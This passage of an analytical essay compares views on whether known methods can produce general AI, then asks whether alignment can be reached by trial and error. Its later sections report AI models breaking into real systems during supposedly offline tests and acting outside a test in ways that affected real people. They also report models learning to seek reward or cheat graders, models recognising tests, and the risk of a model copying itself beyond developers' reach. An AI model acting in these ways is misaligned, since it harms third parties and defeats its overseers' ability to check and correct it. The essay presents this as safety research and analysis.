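| **ARC-AGI-1** | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% |
| | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | o3, with heavy compute | 87.5% |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | By early November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
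| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% standard |

The last scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives Claude's scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

### Standard and adapted set-ups

"Standard" and "adapted" refer to the software around the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up.

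The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent as a reason to distrust the higher figure. ARC Prize had earlier found that a harness can account for much of a score. With one that researchers had built by hand around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness behind the 99.9 per cent score is different because it keeps the model's own reasoning, which gives no hint about any game, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. That score is therefore fair evidence of what the model can do. The standard score of 62.7 per cent shows how much worse the same model does when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

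ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. Memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of game levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even when they solved the games. But the model cost about 340 dollars a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers less than 20.

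### What the ARC record supports

By the standards of 2019, extended reasoning counts as a new idea on these puzzles, because larger models without it kept failing. It grew out of experiments in which models wrote down their steps to get better answers. Chollet was therefore right that larger models alone would not be enough, but the result doesn't support any prediction that the new idea would come from theory.

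The evidence since early 2026 favours the Edisonian view. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published the month ARC-AGI-3 came out, said that low scores on interactive tests suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Within eight months those scores were close to perfect, and the best-documented change was a better way of keeping notes. Someone who expected a fundamental gap should have thought this unlikely.

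Two things weaken the evidence. ARC Prize's analysis covers how GPT-6 Astra played, not how OpenAI trained it, so the training could have included a new idea. Companies can also generate and train on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, used the test's own number code for colours, in which 3 means green, though nobody had told it the code. The designers deliberately made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which reduces this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect a company's training data.

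Doubling the odds, as in the worked example, seems about right. Doubling them again for ARC-AGI-2 would count the same improvement in reasoning twice. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general AI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this in the autumn. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real-life situations lack.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

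In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test of the Einsteinian view. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, predicts that language models will fail. He distinguishes induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from assumptions) and abduction (coming up with a new explanation). He argues that models are good at the first, are quickly mastering the second, and have no mechanism for the third, which matters most when data are scarce. The writer Ian Leslie adds that great scientists are often guided by deep convictions that the data do not support. Michael Faraday, for instance,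 looked for a unity among natural forces partly because he believed that one God had made them. But convictions also mislead people. A developer could run a thousand copies of a model, each with a different conviction, and keep the theories that pass the tests.

The cutoff year determines how much the model has to work out for itself to reach general relativity. By 1911, Einstein had published the principle of equivalence, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with all of this, so its task would be much easier than that of a model with a 1904 cutoff. A model that proposed the mistaken equations Einstein published in 1913 would fail the test, even though it had matched his progress up to that year.

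### Leaks from the future

Several groups have now trained models on old texts. The largest model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). Its developers used mainly English text because they had to check the sources, but Einstein published his early papers on gravity in German.

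Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training data, because old books can be misdated in a catalogue or contain a modern introduction or footnote. Levine and colleagues trained a program to remove such documents, but talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which could pass on hints of later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date doesn't work reliably either.

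It is hard to show that a model's training data contains nothing written after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of whether models trained on historical texts could recall 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models mostly failed to recall events after their cutoff, as they should. But a weak model also fails to recall many events from before its cutoff, so its failure on later ones is little evidence that its training data contains no later text. In the 1911 test, a single page with Einstein's final equations could invalidate the result.

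Poor data and limited compute also hold these models back. Scanning software has to convert each printed page into text, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, which is a thousandth of the public estimate for GPT-4. An Edisonian and an Einsteinian would both expect such a model to fail at general relativity, so its failure would not support either view.

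### Hints from people who know the answer

Experimenters' hindsight is harder to remove from these tests than stray footnotes in the training texts, because it can enter through the prompts and the judging of answers. Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a feature in *Nature*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. When Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. But the model mostly failed, and an evaluator who did not already know about quanta would have had no reason to single out that answer. Hindsight also shaped the gravity prompt, in which Hla gave the model Einstein's own starting point,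 the thought experiment about a person in a lift.

Another problem is that the evidence of the time often allowed more than one answer. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. A model that gave Lorentz's answer would have reasoned well from the available evidence, but a grader with a modern textbook would mark it wrong.

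A fair version of the test would make the model commit to one theory and use it to calculate something, such as how much the sun bends starlight. In 1911, Einstein predicted a shift of 0.83 seconds of arc, and general relativity gives about twice as much. A model that had only recombined its training text would probably repeat the 1911 figure.

The historical models are a long way from this. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters, trained on texts in which the sun goes round the Earth. It occasionally wrote phrases about a moving Earth, but could not sustain an explanation for more than a few sentences. Levine and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested talkie on computer programming, which it had never read about. Given some examples and a program that encodes a message by moving each letter forwards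 by five, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were this simple, though historical models slowly improved with size.

If a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier derived general relativity, that would be very strong evidence against the claim that known methods can't produce fundamental theories. Failure would mean little unless the model could otherwise reason as well as the best models of 2026, and there is probably too little old text to train such a model. Levine and colleagues think they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT. Developers could add reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which need no modern facts, but whoever chose the problems would know which mathematics Einstein had used, and this could influence their choice.

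Other proposed tests don't require training a model on old texts. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a modern model has been trained on the answers and may still recognise them. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests using a discovery too recent to be in the training data, and examining the questions a model asks as well as its answers. This is cheaper than training a model only on texts up to 1911, and researchers can repeat it every year.

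### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. It did this almost perfectly on solar systems it had not seen, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on each planet. Newton's law is

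F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had based its predictions on this law, a few examples should have been enough. But its forces were poor even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find out which law its answers followed. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all of them wrong. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and not on distance at all.

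The test was harder than it looks because the network had almost no way to learn the planets' masses. A star pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet is also harder to move, so its path hardly depends on its mass. The star does wobble in response, but Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 times that distance. The comparison program that did recover Newton's law received the masses as input. But this doesn't explain the network's failure on our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the network only had to learn that the pull points towards the sun and weakens with distance.

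Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They had networks trained on lists of moves reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the errors left the same moves legal. The networks had learned little beyond what is necessary for predicting moves.

Edisonians who believe that accurate prediction forces a network to discover the underlying laws should have expected a different result, so they should now be less confident. Those who rely on reasoning and reinforcement learning have little reason to be less confident, because this small network could not write down a formula, test it or run an experiment.

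ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) comes closer to testing that kind of system. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five imaginary worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. Agents based on language models had up to 24 hours to discover the laws with simulated instruments. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the worlds for physics, ecology and genetics, neither found more than three.

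Scores rose a lot in six months, which slightly favours the Edisonian view. But ARIA reported the best of three attempts and did not subtract points for false laws, so an agent could score well by guessing freely. People also invented the laws, so the agents may never have needed a concept that people did not already have. ARIA leaves open whether models can come up with hypotheses that contradict accepted science.

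### Mathematics

In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the orbit study, told reporters that the result was a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that the system had still combined ideas from the existing literature.

Larger results followed. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if no single broken link would cut off part of a network, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers.

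Most experts had assumed that finding three numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had long built theories on this hypothesis. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to 1.9992, using a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model and that they then simplified and strengthened. For a million numbers this saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, other things being equal, but it disproves the hypothesis. So models can overturn an accepted belief, at least when a proof can settle the matter.

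These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models could only repeat what they had read, but much weaker evidence against the view of Benson-Tilsen, who had asked for new concepts as well as proofs. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026).

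According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis thinks AI must meet a higher standard and come up with groundbreaking conjectures, not just solve one. This is a reasonable demand, but a groundbreaking conjecture can take as long to recognise as a useful concept. Mathematicians could at least count how many papers by other people take up a question or definition that an AI system proposed without being asked.

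On either view, known methods should do best in mathematics, because a program can check a proof exactly. More proofs of old conjectures will therefore help less in deciding between the two views than a modest success in a subject where no program can check the answers.

### Research work

People still tend to choose the question in research. A February research roundup (Anthropic, 2026) discusses a physics paper in which a language model found a simple formula behind very complicated expressions for how particles interact. The main discovery, that a certain quantity was not zero, did not depend on the formula. The roundup describes a pattern in which people identify the problem and models simplify and generalise, and it raises the question of how far this will extend to subjects with less algebra.

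In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on some of its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of test results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

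An Einsteinian would have predicted this finding, but so would many Edisonians, because nobody has a quick, exact way to score a research report, so developers can't yet train models on research as they do on proofs. The finding therefore favors the Einsteinian view only slightly. It would be stronger evidence if the same weaknesses remained after developers had spent several years building better ways to score research. Human researchers would also need to take the same test, since most of them reuse existing ideas most of the time.

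### If AI finds the missing idea

Known methods might also lead to general AI indirectly. Suppose developers keep refining language models until thousands of copies can do AI research, and in 2030 these copies discover a new way of learning that developers use to build general AI. The Einsteinian would have been right that an idea was missing in 2026, even though people reached the goal by refining what they had, as the Edisonian said they could.

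Whether known methods are sufficient therefore depends on what they are meant to achieve. Even if they cannot produce general AI directly, they may be able to produce the research that does. For forecasting, this indirect route matters as much as the direct one, because the time to general AI would then depend on how fast models improve at research.

AI systems could plausibly find the missing idea themselves, because they already do a growing share of AI research and a new training method is fairly easy to check. But Epoch AI found that they reuse old ideas and stop at the first attempt, so they will find refinements more easily than a new way of learning, especially one whose advantage appears only at a large scale. And if Zahavy is right that language models cannot make the jump to a new explanation, they will not find the missing idea however many copies developers run. Einstein's own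 search relied more on testing candidates against old laws than he later remembered, which gives some reason to doubt that the jump is as mysterious as Zahavy thinks.

### Observations to look for

The table below uses the definitions fixed at 1 December 2026. "Weak" means that both views would have given the observation a similar chance.

| Future observation | Which view it would favour | Strength |
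|---|---|---|
| **Models learn a new job over several months and keep their old skills, with no new idea** | Edisonian on sufficiency | Strong |
| **They still can't do this after years of heavy spending on it** | Einsteinian on sufficiency | Moderate, growing each year |
| **Researchers derive a new way of learning on paper, predict its advantage and turn out to be right** | Einsteinian on sufficiency and source | Strong |
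| **Researchers find an equally important method by trial and explain it later** | Einsteinian on sufficiency, Edisonian on source | Strong |
| **A clean 1911 model commits to general relativity and calculates the right bending of starlight** | Edisonian on sufficiency | Very strong |
| **A small 1911 model fails** | Neither | None |
| **A 1911 model that reasons as well as the best of 2026 fails many times** | Einsteinian on sufficiency | Weak, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too |
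| **Agents find nearly all the laws of invented worlds, including laws that need unfamiliar concepts** | Edisonian on sufficiency | Moderate |
| **AI proves more old conjectures** | Edisonian on sufficiency | Weak |
| **Mathematicians in several fields adopt a concept that an AI system proposed unasked** | Edisonian on sufficiency | Strong |
| **Models quickly master the next ARC test** | Edisonian on sufficiency | Weak, since both sides now expect it |
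| **Somebody derives a limit that models built with known methods cannot pass, and new models stop there** | Einsteinian on sufficiency and understanding | Very strong |
| **AI systems built with known methods discover the idea that general AI needs** | Each view in part | Strong against anyone who said that only people could find it |

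## Whether AI can be made safe by trial and error

Even if developers can build general AI by refining known methods, they may not be able to make it safe in the same way. They can make a model more capable by trying many changes and keeping whatever raises its scores, but to make it safe they also have to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested, including some where a single mistake would do great harm. Researchers call this work **alignment**, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Some think they can do it by experimenting on today's models, and others think they need a basic theory first.

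### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, described the first approach in his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment". He considered the possibility that people will build general AI without any "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*). This is the Edisonian view that better engineering is enough, though Christiano treated it only as a serious possibility.

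He argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on general AI built from known methods because they can start at once, whereas they can do little to prepare for a design that nobody has thought of. General AI built from known methods might also come early, leaving less time to prepare. Even if the research failed, a clear demonstration that nobody could align such systems would give developers a reason to agree not to build them.

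Christiano did not think known methods were safe without changes. A system that learns to win people's approval might learn to deceive them if that works better than helping them. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. If one copy describes a long program as harmless, the other can point to the line that deletes the user's files, and the judge only has to check that line. Researchers can test debate on existing models by counting how often the judges get the right answer.

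Prosaic alignment need not mean trial and error. In *AMA* (2021), Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He later worked on a proof system meant to explain why a model behaves as it does, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He expected engineers to build general AI from known methods but wanted substantial theory to make it safe.

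### Pointing a rocket at the Moon

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that theory should come first. His 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is set in a world where people have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but don't have calculus or Newton's laws. One character, Alfonso, assumes that a crew can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it and steering. The other, Beth, replies that nobody knows where to point it, even in principle. Her institute therefore studies the easier problem of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever.

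An example shows why she doesn't just recommend more firing practice. If a gunner fires level from a mountain five kilometres high, without air resistance, the ball takes about 32 seconds to fall. At 1 kilometre per second, it lands 32 kilometres away. Every test at ordinary speeds fits the rule that distance equals speed times 32 seconds, which predicts that a ball fired at 7.9 kilometres per second will land about 250 kilometres away. But that ball never lands, because the ground curves away as fast as the ball falls.

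MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* applies the rocket analogy to AI, distinguishing the problem of reaching the right destination from those of building a rocket that doesn't explode and choosing where to land. Its suggested benchmark is whether anyone could program an enormously powerful computer to reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

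MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* uses logical uncertainty to illustrate what would go wrong without the theory. Logical uncertainty is doubt about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as the trillionth digit of π. Standard probability theory can't represent this doubt because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. MIRI worried that people who can't describe good reasoning by a real, limited machine can't say what they are trying to build, not that a particular AI would crash while working out a digit.

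The analogy holds only if advanced AI obeys laws as simple as those of motion, and nobody has found such laws. In 2016 MIRI researchers devised a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but it is far too slow for practical use. MIRI later gave up hope of completing its theory in time and began campaigning for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Its experience is good evidence that the theory is hard to find, but not that developers can do without it.

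### Whether developers can see the failures

Trial and error works when failures are visible, survivable and similar to the ones that will come later. Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe without a full theory, including the F-1 rocket engine. They could see when the F-1's flame became unstable, no one was flying on the engines that blew up, and each new engine behaved much like the last.

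AI failures can stay hidden for months, even when the developer has a record of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, so the fourth break-in, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

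Even careful testing can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 3 out of every 10,000 cases, the chance that 10,000 independent tests all go well is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Therefore, 10,000 tests without a failure can't confidently rule out 3,000 failures in ten million uses. They are even weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when tested.

Models often recognise tests, and one might fear that they behave better in them than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite for models prone to reasoning about how they are being tested, which respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI warns that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that tests which look realistic to one generation of models may look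 artificial to the next.

Some failures don't show in a model's behaviour until somebody designs a test for them. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do the task, or to do whatever earns a high grade. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Apollo, a company that studies deceptive AI, worked with OpenAI to tell them apart. They trained versions of o3 on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. This result favours the Edisonians because an experiment revealed the hidden failure, though the experimenters first had to suspect it was there.

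### Whether people can survive them

Most failures so far have been survivable. After a SpaceX rocket blew up in 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (2023) that the company could try again once it had repaired the launch pad. AI developers have also been able to fix problems and try again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did in such tests, and has since stopped doing so.

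Critics of trial and error object that a much more capable system might do something nobody could undo, such as copying itself beyond its developers' reach or helping to cause mass deaths. Edisonians reply that developers can first test weaker models under safeguards and learn from them how to handle stronger ones.

The best outside check on progress so far comes from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect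 a higher risk if there were one.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. If the reviewers are right, developers are working to remove what makes failures survivable. Anthropic's own risk rating has already risen since Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the previous summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

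### Whether later models will fail in the same way

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that the new ones are not secretly and severely misaligned. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) is blunter about tests on current models: "They cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

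A model that learns bad behaviour on one kind of task sometimes behaves badly on others too, but not always. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments, and nobody had a theory that would have predicted both results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to recommend theft and praise Hitler. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the faultiest exercises they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated constantly on graded tasks but still refused to help with terrorism, unless the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer and made the grader visible.

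Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training had not covered, and the gains lasted when people tried to undo them. Researchers have also found fixes for bad behaviour by experiment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three that worked in an Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat and then became more broadly harmful. One was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, apparently because cheating was then no longer a sign that the model was badly behaved.

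These results make it reasonable to expect lessons from one model to apply to a slightly better one trained in much the same way, but they give much less reason to expect those lessons to apply to a system that can outwit its testers or one that learns by a different method.

### A theory borrowed from population genetics

Several groups have begun to look for laws that would predict when the lessons carry over. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) had warned of the need for such laws. It compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a strong theory.

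The new work treats reinforcement learning as a kind of natural selection, in which patterns of behaviour that earn reward become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes the process. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance(trait, weight) / average weight

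where the weight is how strongly training favours each attempt.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at programming tasks and succeeds in 50. Skipping a safety check saves time, and the model skips it in 30 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Training gives each success a weight of 1.1 and each failure a weight of 0.9. The share of attempts that skip the check then rises from 40 per cent to (30 × 1.1 + 10 × 0.9)/100, or 42 per cent, although nobody meant to reward skipping it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models.

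*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to make predictions before training starts. Its two main inputs are how common a behaviour is initially and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. They also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different scoring methods.

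The most ambitious version is Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, pointed to the same conclusion.

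A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each round in which a strategy is rewarded multiplies its weight by 1.02, and that reward-seeking starts out a million times rarer than a habit suited to one type of task. After 1,000 rounds on that type, both have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking is still a million times rarer. If developers instead divide the 1,000 rounds evenly among ten types of task, the habit succeeds in only 100 of them and grows about 7-fold. Reward-seeking succeeds in all 1,000, grows about 400-million-fold, and ends up about 55 times as common as the habit.

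The evidence on real models is mixed. vigji (2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, but that is a guess made after the result was known. The framework will be much more credible when somebody uses it to predict which models will seek reward and which won't.

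Using the Price equation to predict the effects of training has limits that more fitting will not remove. The equation is true by definition, so it can predict only with the further assumption that a trait's advantage stays roughly steady during training. To measure that advantage, researchers must already have thought of the trait and seen it in some of the model's attempts. The result is a theory of how training changes behaviour, found partly by experiment. It is much more useful to a developer than MIRI's work on ideal reasoning, but it cannot be used to predict what a system far more capable than today's would try to do.

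### How much warning there would be

If known methods are enough for general AI, planners can forecast progress from compute and past gains in efficiency, and prepare safeguards for each stage. But those forecasts can be badly wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected the roughly twofold acceleration it found at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

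Training compute is also becoming a less reliable sign that a model may be dangerous. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fall below that threshold.

Finding a missing idea could leave far less time for trial and error. Suppose somebody finds a learning method that needs a hundredth of the compute. If effective compute normally grows 25-fold a year, as estimates from test scores suggest, the first company to use the method at full scale would gain about 17 months of progress at once. The old argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky over the size of innovations therefore matters for safety. A new method might start out weak, which would give some notice, but companies would already have the computers to scale it up, whereas they had to buy them for the transformer.

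A new kind of AI system might also make old safety lessons obsolete. In Shapira's *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Byrnes expects a brain-like successor to language models to be much less friendly. Developers would then need to recognise the change and repeat their trials on small versions before building a large one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubts that they would recognise it in time. He writes that each new model scores a little higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether it has crossed a threshold. He does not trust this method to catch a sudden step before it happens.
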